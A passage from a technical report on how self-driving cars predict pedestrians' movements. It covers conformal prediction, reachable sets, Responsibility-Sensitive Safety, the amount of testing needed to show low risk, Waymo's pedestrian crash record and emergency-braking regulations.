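The proof assumes that new and old cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new city, a snowfall, a school holiday or the car's own behavior could break this assumption.

Suppose engineers collect calibration data around cars that drive normally, then add the circles to the planner. The car now slows earlier and keeps farther away. People at the kerb notice and start crossing in front of it more often, so the forecast errors measured in the old recordings no longer match the errors the car now makes. Lindemann and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the car's actions do not affect how pedestrians move. They consider this approximately true for a car that drives cautiously.

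Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured how often conformal regions miss when vehicles' behaviour changes after calibration. They simulated three vehicles that reacted to one another and all used conformal regions, with a target miss rate of 10%. Calibrating once in advance gave a miss rate of 40.4%. Recalibrating after each change in behaviour reduced it to 11.0%, and also retraining the predictor each time reduced it to 7.1%. In a test with two vehicles, calibrating once gave far fewer misses than intended, 0.3% against a target of 15%, and the car was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck.

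Repeated recalibration settles only if each change in the regions changes behaviour less than the previous one did. In a longer run of the three-vehicle test, the version without retraining started to drift again.

Another option is to simulate how people would react to each plan before the robot carries it out. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten simulated pedestrians. The regions contained the whole predicted path 93% of the time, compared with 85% for regions calculated in advance. Both exceeded the guaranteed minimum of 75%. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 96% to 99% of runs, no better than the 99% for the simpler method. The test pedestrians also followed the same rules as those in the robot's internal simulation, which real pedestrians won't.

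### Adjusting the regions on the move

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. It enlarges the region after a miss and shrinks it slightly after each success. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use the rule

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t),$$

where $\delta$ is the target miss rate, $\delta_t$ is the rate used to draw the current region, $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 1% and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0495 and each success raises it by 0.0005. It takes 99 successes to cancel one miss, which is how the rule holds the long-run average at 1%.

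The guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate. Over 1,000 forecasts, about ten may miss, and those ten could be the ones that matter for safety. The formal result also covers only forecasts one step ahead. Feedback on longer forecasts comes late, because the error in a 2-second forecast is known only after 2 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h could have made a complete emergency stop.

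The guarantee also depends on letting the region grow without limit. In the example, a single miss pushes $\delta_t$ from 0.01 to below zero, which makes the region infinite for about 80 forecasts, or eight seconds at ten forecasts per second. Adjusting $\delta_t$ more slowly avoids this but takes longer to react.

In practice, designers may limit the size of the prediction region and give up the coverage guarantee. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, capped the region's radius at 1 metre for a robot moving among 20 simulated pedestrians. They aimed for 90% coverage, but when a fast stream of people crossed the robot's route, coverage with adaptive circles fell to 52% at one point. At the same point, coverage was 74% with ellipses that stretched in the direction of recent errors, and the ellipses' average area was 60%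 smaller than the circles'.

The ellipses didn't make the robot safe in unfamiliar crowds. It collided in 2% of runs when people behaved as in training, 13% when streams of people merged, 21% when they crossed its route and 24% when they sped up partway through. The best earlier method did worse in all three unfamiliar settings, colliding in 20% to 30% of runs. *CoCoNav* (2026) also uses a feedback rule from control engineering to bound the long-run miss rate, but this bound means little for a single pedestrian who is in view for four seconds.

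### 99% of whom?

Even if every assumption holds, 99% coverage is an average over all pedestrians. Suppose that out of 1,000 pedestrians, 990 carry on as expected and 10 step out suddenly. If the regions contain 985 of the first group and 5 of the second, overall coverage is 99%, but coverage among those who step out is 50%. Overall coverage would still be 99% if the regions contained all of the first group and none of the second.

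This is likely in practice, because forecast errors are largest for people who step out suddenly. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each kind of individual without assumptions about the data. According to *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), a method designed to do so would have to output uselessly large regions when cases vary continuously, as pedestrians' positions and speeds do.

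Engineers can calibrate separately for groups that the car can recognise beforehand, such as people standing within a metre of the kerb. The car cannot recognise beforehand which of them will step out. If 10% do, 99% coverage of the group means that the regions miss at most 1 person in 100, and so at most 10% of those who step out. This requires a much larger region around everyone who stands at a kerb. Each group also needs its own calibration cases, again at least 1,199 if the allowed 1% miss rate is divided equally among 12 forecast steps.

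### Reachable sets

Worst-case reasoning accounts for rare behaviour by using a reachable set, which contains every position a pedestrian could occupy by a given time under assumed limits on speed and acceleration. If a person can run at up to 3 m/s in any direction, the set after 2 seconds is a circle with a radius of 6 metres. If she also starts from rest and can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², the radius is 4.5 metres.

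If the car stays out of the set until it has stopped, it can't hit anyone who keeps within the limits. This guarantee doesn't depend on training data or probabilities, and it protects the woman at the kerb as much as anyone else. But a car that needs 2 seconds to stop from 50 km/h would have to allow for everyone within 6 metres of its path, a distance of nearly two traffic lanes.

A short calculation shows what this does to the car's speed. Let $s$ be a pedestrian's distance from the strip that the car will sweep, $u$ her assumed top speed, $\tau$ the delay before the car brakes and $a$ its deceleration. If she sets off while the car is still far enough away, it can stop. If she sets off later, its front must get past before she reaches the strip. Both conditions hold only if

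$$v \le 2a\left(\frac{s}{u} - \tau\right).$$

The table is for a car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a total delay of 0.6 seconds, half of which is needed to confirm that the pedestrian has moved. As before, the strip extends 1.2 metres to each side of the centre line of the car's path.

| Pedestrian's distance from the middle | Top speed if she can only walk (1.4 m/s) | Top speed if she can run (3 m/s) |
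|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 19 km/h | Car must stop |
| 3.5 m | 60 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 5.0 m | 122 km/h | 38 km/h |

For a person 2.5 metres away who might run, no speed is low enough, because she could be in front of the car in 0.43 seconds and the brakes take 0.6 to act. A busy shopping street has someone at that distance almost all the time. A car that followed this rule strictly would never get down the street, though human drivers do so every day and rarely hit anyone. (The calculation is also generous to the car, since it ignores the chance that she runs into its side.)

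*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of two automated vehicles at a zebra crossing, where a conventional reachable set for one pedestrian keeps both from moving. The paper proposes calculating a smaller set from recordings of people in the same mode of behaviour. The smaller set is more useful, but it makes the protection depend on data again. The protection also fails if the software misidentifies the mode, much as Uber's software mislabelled the pedestrian in Tempe.

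### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Designers can also relax the bounds to cover only what a careful driver would have to allow for, rather than everything that is physically possible. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Intel's Mobileye division proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The paper argues that no car can rule out every accident and that a driver who allowed for the extreme worst case could not drive at all. RSS therefore turns the legal duty of care into formulas.

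For someone standing in the car's lane, the formula is close to the ordinary stopping distance. It assumes that the car may still be accelerating, at a rate $a_+$, during its response time $\rho$:

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_+\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a_+\rho)^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h that accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 0.3-second response time, then brakes at 8 m/s², needs 17.4 metres to stop, compared with 16.2 metres if it doesn't accelerate before braking. The formula is simple enough to check by proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars following the RSS rules for traffic in a line don't collide.

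What can be guaranteed for a pedestrian beside the lane depends on how fast she might move towards it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes this manageable by requiring the car to guard only against behaviour that a reasonable driver would expect. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a similar limit in work on reachable sets, which excludes any behaviour that would make the other person solely responsible for a crash.

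A guarantee of this kind covers only crashes that would be the car's fault, and a pedestrian can die in one that isn't. As *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) summarises it, RSS would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed its rules. But pedestrians haven't agreed to any rules, and a small child can't be expected to follow them. Excluding illegal behaviour from the safety model could also repeat the flaw in Uber's software in Tempe, which made no allowance for jaywalkers. The model should always account for someone already crossing the road, whoever has right of way.

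### IEEE 2846

Any relaxed bound requires agreement on what behaviour is reasonable to expect. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the minimum set of assumptions that a safety model must consider. An IEEE overview (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

The standard covers common driving situations. For a pedestrian crossing the car's path, the overview lists limits on speed, response time and how quickly the pedestrian changes direction. For people who may be hidden at a junction, it lists limits on acceleration, braking and change of direction. These limits appear as symbols such as $v_{\max}$, without numbers, so each developer has to choose the values.

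The area a pedestrian could reach depends heavily on the assumed speed. The studies that IEEE collected include an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one study, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running, which is about a champion sprinter's top speed. After 2 seconds, these speeds give circles with radii of 3.0, 9.2 and 24.8 metres, and the largest has about 68 times the area of the smallest. Two companies could both consider every assumption on the list, choose different speeds, and build cars that behave very differently around the same person.

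A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing values, updating them as a situation develops and checking them against how the safety model behaves. IEEE's working group notes that complying with it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE (2026) reported in May that an amendment to the main standard adds situations and kinds of road user. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. They know the subject well, but they have a commercial interest in bounds that let their cars keep moving.

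### Slowing for people the car can't see

A reachable set normally starts from a detected person. To protect people the car's sensors can't detect, the software has to assume there is a person at the edge of each hidden area, such as the front of a parked van, and drive so that the car could avoid hitting that person if they came out.

A better trajectory predictor wouldn't change the outcome if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van and into the car's path 8 metres ahead. With the same 0.6-second delay and braking of 8 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h would hit her at full speed, because it covers 8.3 metres before the brakes act. From 40 km/h it would hit her at 36 km/h, and from 30 km/h at 17 km/h. It could stop in time only from about 27 km/h or less.

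Applied strictly, the rule would make a car crawl past every parked vehicle. Designers can relax it by estimating how likely it is that somebody is there, or by accepting a small chance of a low-speed impact. Both are judgements about risk and should depend on the place. A car should pass a line of cars much more slowly outside a school at drop-off time, as in Santa Monica, than beside a warehouse at night.

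### Monitors that catch a failing forecast

A runtime monitor checks the software while the car is driving. The simplest kind compares earlier forecasts with where people are now. If the predictor expected a pedestrian to stand still but she has moved towards the road, the car can discard the forecast and assume she might move anywhere within her reachable set.

The monitor has to distinguish movement from measurement noise. With an error of 5 centimetres in each measured position, the difference between two positions has a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off after 21 centimetres of apparent movement. At walking speed and ten updates a second, the alarm usually takes two updates to go off, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

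If the noise is independent from one update to the next, the same alarm will also go off by mistake about once every 74 seconds for each person standing still. With 20 such people in view, a false alarm occurs roughly every four seconds. That may be acceptable if the car responds by easing off the accelerator, but not if it brakes hard. Lindemann and colleagues cite earlier work that uses conformal prediction to limit how often a monitor misses a failure, although this too relies on new cases resembling old ones.

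Other monitors check the car's plan without having to verify the forecast. IEEE's overview describes one that runs alongside the planner and confirms that each planned trajectory is consistent with the safety model's assumptions. If a trajectory fails, the car can carry out a stop that it has already checked. Such a monitor can protect the woman at the kerb before she moves, if its assumptions allow for her stepping out. It can't protect someone the detector has missed if it gets its list of pedestrians from that detector.

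### Does the backup fail for the same reasons?

Independent emergency braking is the last protection. It makes its own short-term forecast, so it can work when the main predictor has failed. It adds less protection if the two systems tend to fail at the same time.

Suppose the main system misses one dangerous encounter in 10,000 and the backup misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, they both miss the same encounter about once in a million. But if half of the main system's misses happen in conditions that also make the backup fail, such as when a van hides a pedestrian, they both miss about one encounter in 20,000, which is about 50 times as many. The backup's own failure rate barely changes, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

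| Cause of failure | Does a simple emergency brake share it? |
|---|---|
| Software discards a person's track after a change of label | No, if it has its own tracker and ignores labels |
| Predictor has learned the habits of another place | No, if it has no learned predictor |
| Camera can't see in the dark | Only if it relies on the same camera |
| Person standing still suddenly steps out | Partly, because it reacts only once she moves |
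| Person hidden behind a vehicle | Yes, for any sensor on the car that needs a clear view |
| Slippery road or faulty brakes | Yes |

The backup helps most against faults in complicated software. An active backup with its own radar and tracker would not have shared the labelling fault in Tempe. A second braking system could have done little more than the first in Santa Monica, where the problem was a hidden child and the car's speed.

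A main system and its backup aren't independent if both assume that a person who is standing still will stay there, even if they come from different suppliers and run different code. A developer can measure how often they fail together by collecting the encounters in which the main system failed, in simulation or on a test track, and running the backup on those alone. If the backup prevents 99% of collisions in general but only 50% in those encounters, the safety argument should use 50%.

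## How much testing would show that the risk is low enough?

A developer who says that a car misses only one dangerous encounter in 10,000 needs enough tests to support that number, and rare failures take a lot of tests. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of a perfect record is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a perfect record would be only 5% likely:

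$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a predictor makes no dangerous errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A predictor that made no dangerous error on any of the roughly 1,950 pedestrians in ETH/UCY could therefore still have a true failure rate as high as 1 in 650, and a car on a busy shopping street could pass 650 people in a morning.

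### Miles per pedestrian death

Traffic crashes in the United States killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). The mileage figures in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) add up to 3,294 billion miles for that year, or one pedestrian death per 465 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars kill pedestrians no more often than that, a company would need them to drive three times as far, about 1.4 billion miles, without killing a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates that pedestrian deaths fell about 8% in 2025, which raises the requirement to 1.5 billion miles.

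Each death during the test raises it further. In the table, $n$ is the number of miles driven.

| Pedestrian deaths during the test | Upper bound on deaths per mile | Miles needed to match the 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.4 billion |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 2.2 billion |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.9 billion |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 4.9 billion |

A car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the test that allows no deaths. If it kills pedestrians half as often as human drivers do, it has only a 22% chance of covering 1.4 billion miles without killing one. If it kills them a tenth as often, the chance is 74%.

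Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Even with no pedestrian deaths, that distance could only show that the pedestrian death rate is below one per 90 million miles, a limit about five times the national rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the fleet's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet added about 100 million miles in six months. At that pace, it would reach 1.4 billion miles in early 2032, or sooner if it keeps growing.

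The national average is a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, where few people walk. Drivers on city streets probably kill more pedestrians per mile, so a robotaxi fleet would need fewer miles to show that it matches their rate.

### Dependent cases and software updates

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but Avineri and colleagues' 59,095 overlapping test forecasts came from at most about 420 people. If cases come in clusters of $m$ (about 140 here), and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures in the same cluster, the equivalent number of independent cases is

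$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If forecasts for the same person are uncorrelated, a perfect score on a test set like that would bound the failure rate at 1 in 19,700. With a correlation of 0.1, the bound is about 1 in 1,300. If all the forecasts for one person succeed or fail together, it is 1 in 140.

Fleet miles are also not statistically independent. Every car runs the same software, so a fault in how it handles school zones affects all of them at once. A third of Waymo's miles come from Phoenix, and driving the same dry streets again adds little evidence about how the cars perform in snow.

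Software updates cause a harder problem, because the miles driven before an update were driven by a system no longer in use. Waymo's fleet covered about 17 million miles a month in early 2026. If a company replaced its software every month and counted only the miles since the last update, a month at that pace without a pedestrian death would put an upper bound on the death rate of one per 5.6 million miles, which is 83 times the national rate.

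Counting the miles driven on every software version assumes that no update made the car much more dangerous, and even a small chance that one did matters. If an update has a 1% chance of raising the death rate a hundredfold and otherwise changes nothing, the expected death rate nearly doubles.

Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It defends this by pointing out that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine systems from several manufacturers, that recent miles make up most of its total, and that it evaluates each new release separately before deployment. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the technology's record so far, but it gives little evidence about the next release, so the case for that release depends on the separate evaluation.

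### Ways to need fewer miles

The simplest way to reduce the test miles needed is to count injuries instead of deaths. US crashes injured an estimated 71,635 pedestrians in 2024, or one per 46 million miles, so 138 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the software matches that rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses the same reasoning to argue that 6.1 million miles with trained operators could reveal moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. But a low injury rate implies a low death rate only if crashes that injure pedestrians are fatal about as often with the software driving as with a human driving. A car that occasionally fails to brake at all will hit people at full speed and kill a larger share of them than a car that always brakes hard.

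Near misses are more common still. If a fleet has 1,000 near misses for every collision, engineers can estimate its collision rate from a much shorter drive, as long as near misses and collisions have the same causes. Software that brakes late for everyone will cause many near misses, but a fault like the one in Uber's software, which sometimes discarded a pedestrian's track, might cause very few before someone is killed.

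A scenario catalogue saves miles by testing dangerous situations directly. Engineers list the kinds of encounter a car will have, estimate how often each one happens ($w_i$), and measure how often the car fails in it ($p_i$). The overall failure rate per encounter is

$$P = \sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle in one encounter in 10,000. For such cases to add no more than one failure per 10 million encounters, the car must fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 of them. Showing this takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Random driving would take about 30 million encounters to produce that many cases. The result depends on which situations are listed for testing and how often each is assumed to occur. If people step out ten times as often near schools, the risk from these cases is ten times as high there, and a situation that nobody listed is counted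 as having zero risk.

The catalogue should also reflect the conditions in which pedestrians die, or it would leave out much of the risk. According to NHTSA, 76% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened in the dark and 73% happened away from intersections. In 27% of the fatal crashes, the pedestrian had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%.

Importance sampling does something similar inside a simulator. Engineers make dangerous events more common than they are in reality, then correct for this when they count the failures. If $q(x)$ is how often the simulator produces a case $x$ and $p(x)$ is how often it occurs on the road, the estimated failure rate over $n$ runs is

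$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_j]\;\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}.$$

Suppose pedestrians suddenly step out in one real encounter in 10,000 but in half of the simulated ones. Each simulated collision after a sudden step then counts as 0.0002 of a collision. If 10,000 runs produce 25 such collisions, the estimated collision rate is 1 in 2 million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce 25 such collisions.

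That estimate covers only sudden steps. The other 5,000 runs were ordinary encounters. If none of them ended in a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,667 on their failure rate, which is far too weak to be useful. The method therefore works only if engineers already know which cases are dangerous and how common they are on the road.

Engineers can also search for failures, for example by letting an algorithm adjust a simulated pedestrian's timing until the car hits her. This is probably the fastest way to find a fault, especially one that appears only with certain pedestrians at certain moments. But because the algorithm chooses the cases, 50 collisions in 1,000 attempts don't mean that the car has a 5% failure rate. Finding no collisions doesn't prove that the car is safe either, since the search may have been poor.

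Tests with dummies on a track use the real sensors, tyres and brakes, but nobody can run many of them. Thirty successful runs put an upper bound of about 1 in 10 on the failure rate. Track tests are mainly useful for checking a simulator, which can then run the same scenario thousands of times.

Replaying real crashes avoids having to invent scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The first result is less impressive, since a car that obeys speed limits and red lights will rarely start the kinds of crash that people start. The second tests the software's reactions. Neither covers crashes that only software would cause,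 such as the one in Tempe.

### When is a simulated failure rate believable?

Simulating a billion miles can make the statistical error tiny, but it doesn't reduce the error in the simulator itself. Simulated vehicles hit Wang, Ebel and colleagues' human-like pedestrian model about a third as often as they hit CARLA's standard one. Running either version a thousand times longer would have made its collision rate more precise without showing which rate was closer to reality.

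Engineers can test a simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements. It should reproduce the car's stopping distance on a track and the detector's mistakes in rain. If it predicts ten hard-braking events per thousand miles in a city, the real fleet should have about ten. These checks work best for common events. A simulator that predicts hard braking accurately may still be wrong about collisions, because collisions depend on the rare behaviour for which its designers had the least data.

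Simulation is much better at comparing two releases than at estimating deaths per mile. If both releases face the same simulated pedestrians, some of the simulator's errors affect both equally and cancel out in the comparison. But those errors can still distort the absolute death rate, which has to be right to support a claim of one death per billion miles.

### An attentive driver as the yardstick

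Another way to avoid counting rare crashes is to ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the same collision. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argues that beating drivers at their worst would be too easy a test, and that the benchmark should reflect how a safe driver normally behaves.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo compares its software with a reference driver it calls NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The tests cover the software's response to conflicts that someone else starts. Waymo compares how often the software and the reference driver collide, and how often each has a collision that would injure someone.

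The reference driver's reaction time comes from data on people who were looking at the road when a conflict began. In simplified form,

$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b\,t_{\text{ramp-up}},$$

where the ramp-up time is roughly how long the situation takes to become clearly dangerous. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering $a$.

The choice of reference driver can decide the result. Suppose the woman at the kerb steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s². A reference driver who takes 1 second to brake hits her at 35 km/h, while one who takes half a second stops a metre short of her. Software that brakes after 0.7 seconds would hit her at about 20 km/h, so it does better than the slower driver but worse than the faster one.

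A model like this lets engineers judge a single encounter, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica crash. It also holds the car to a higher standard than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. However, as in Santa Monica, a test of responses doesn't check whether a careful driver would already have slowed down.

### Waymo's record with pedestrians

The strongest evidence about actual harm comes from cars that carry the public. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, the reduction was 93%, with 7 crashes compared with the 93 expected from human drivers.

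The expected number comes from police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It marks the pedestrian result as statistically significant but gives no confidence interval beside it. If we treat the 7 crashes as random events and the expected number as exact, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97% fewer crashes.

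Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the paper on the first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, and that a later one extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. The overall reduction has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even contacts too minor for most people to call the police about, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called them. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard than human drivers did, with an interval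 of 60% to 75%.

Their study is inconclusive about pedestrians. It counted one Waymo crash, a rate 76% below that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 97% fewer crashes to 69% more. Four crashes would have put Waymo almost level with human drivers. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement, because they classed 33 of the 39 pedestrian incidents reported by all companies as too minor to count.

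The two studies also use very different crash rates for human drivers. The table applies several rates to Waymo's 271.3 million miles and its 7 pedestrian injury crashes.

| Human rate used for comparison | Expected crashes | Waymo's difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 93 | −93% | −97% to −84% |
| The same, without the correction for unreported injuries | 63 | −89% | −96% to −77% |
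| IIHS rate for whole urban areas | 23 | −69% | −88% to −37% |
| All pedestrian injuries per mile in the US | 6 | +19% | −52% to +144% |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because the national figure includes freeways and rural roads, but it shows how much the result depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. The IIHS rate excludes freeways but doesn't account for how much Waymo drives in dense neighbourhoods, so it probably understates how many pedestrians people would hit there. It also includes some crashes without injuries and comes from an earlier period. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for location, which probably explains much of the gap between 23 and 63. The fair figure is probably between 69% and 93%. Either would be a large improvement, and random variation in 7 crashes wouldn't explain it.

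### Criticism and replies

Some critics think the average human driver is too low a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in the headline of its report on the IIHS results. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a car that crashes less often than human drivers isn't necessarily safe, since the human crash rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers.

Waymo replies that the comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are, and that attentive drivers' crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Drunk drivers alone don't explain the result. NHTSA estimates that 15% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024 involved a driver with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%. Removing the same share from Waymo's benchmark lowers the expected number from 93 to 79, and Waymo's actual number, 7, is still 91% lower. Distracted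 drivers are harder to remove from the benchmark because the data on them are much poorer.

A study of insurance claims addresses another possible bias, the age of human drivers' cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. The claims cover everyone injured, so they don't give a separate figure for pedestrians.

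Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found that the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes they counted. This seriously complicates comparisons of all injuries, though Waymo points out that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by the same 82%. Empty cars hardly affect the pedestrian figure, because they can injure a pedestrian as badly as full ones.

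Outsiders can check the crash counts, since federal rules require companies to report crashes and Waymo publishes the report numbers it used. The mileage comes only from Waymo, and most of its competitors publish little or none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. Pedestrian crashes make up about 4% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 9% in its human benchmark. But the pedestrian share can fall either because a company hits fewer pedestrians or because other drivers hit its cars more often, so it can't replace a rate of pedestrian crashes per mile.

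### Why the record doesn't belong to the predictor

A low pedestrian injury rate depends on the sensors, the predictor, the planner, the brakes, the remote staff who help cars in situations they can't handle, and the company's choice of streets. The rate doesn't show how much each of these contributed. For example, if the predictor wrongly forecasts that a woman at the kerb will stay there, but the planner has kept the car to 30 km/h, the car may still be able to stop in time, and the error then doesn't appear in the crash count.

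Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be weak evidence about another company's car that used the same predictor but passed people at 50 km/h. At that speed, the same prediction error could injure a pedestrian. The car might also lack lidar or have a tracker that loses people more often.

Waymo's safety record also depends on where its cars drove. The reduction in all injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, partly because human drivers' recorded injury-crash rate is nearly three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. All five of Waymo's areas have little snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

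Experience with Cruise, a former competitor, supports that warning, because Waymo's record would have been a poor guide to Cruise's, even in the same city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Cruise's early driverless operation in San Francisco with human ride-hail driving. Cruise's rate of crashes involving vulnerable road users wasn't dramatically different from the human rate, though it had driven only about a quarter of a million miles in driverless service.

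A company that moves to a new city therefore has to collect some of the evidence again. If human drivers there injure pedestrians at the rate in Waymo's benchmark, one crash per 2.9 million miles, the fleet would need to drive almost 9 million miles without injuring a pedestrian to show that it does no worse than they do. That is slightly more than Waymo has driven in Atlanta. Until then, the safety case for the new city depends on how closely its streets, weather and pedestrians resemble those where the cars already drive.

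## What do regulations and safety standards ask for?

None of the main rules in force in December 2026 limits the error in pedestrian predictions. Rules on automatic emergency braking (AEB) require track tests to see whether a car hits a dummy. Rules on driverless cars mostly require the manufacturer to show that the vehicle as a whole is safe. Engineering standards describe how to make the case for safety but let the developer choose the numerical limits.

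### Emergency braking rules

The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. Its current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to warn the driver and brake in time to avoid touching a pedestrian test dummy in six situations.

| Situation | Car's speed | Dummy's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right, near edge of the car | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
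| Adult crosses from the right, middle of the car | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crosses from the left | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | Day |
| Child crosses from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | 0 | Day and dark |
| Adult walks ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and dark |

Testers run the dark tests once with dipped headlights and once with full beam, in no more than 0.2 lux, roughly moonlight. The track is dry, and there is no rain or fog.

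Large carmakers must comply from 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years. It cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The extension is not final, despite the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. NHTSA's earlier amendments, issued in November 2024, corrected an error in the test with the hidden child but kept the no-contact requirement.

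Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), finds the proposed delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed the arrival of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. Carmakers have opposed the rule itself, and their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review it.

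Outside the US, many countries apply UN Regulation 152. Its official text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), requires pedestrian AEB to work at 20 to 60 km/h but permits some collisions at higher speeds within that range. A car must avoid the test dummy when travelling at up to 40 km/h, or 42 km/h when lightly loaded. From 50 km/h, it may hit the dummy at up to 25 km/h, and from 60 km/h, at up to 35 km/h.

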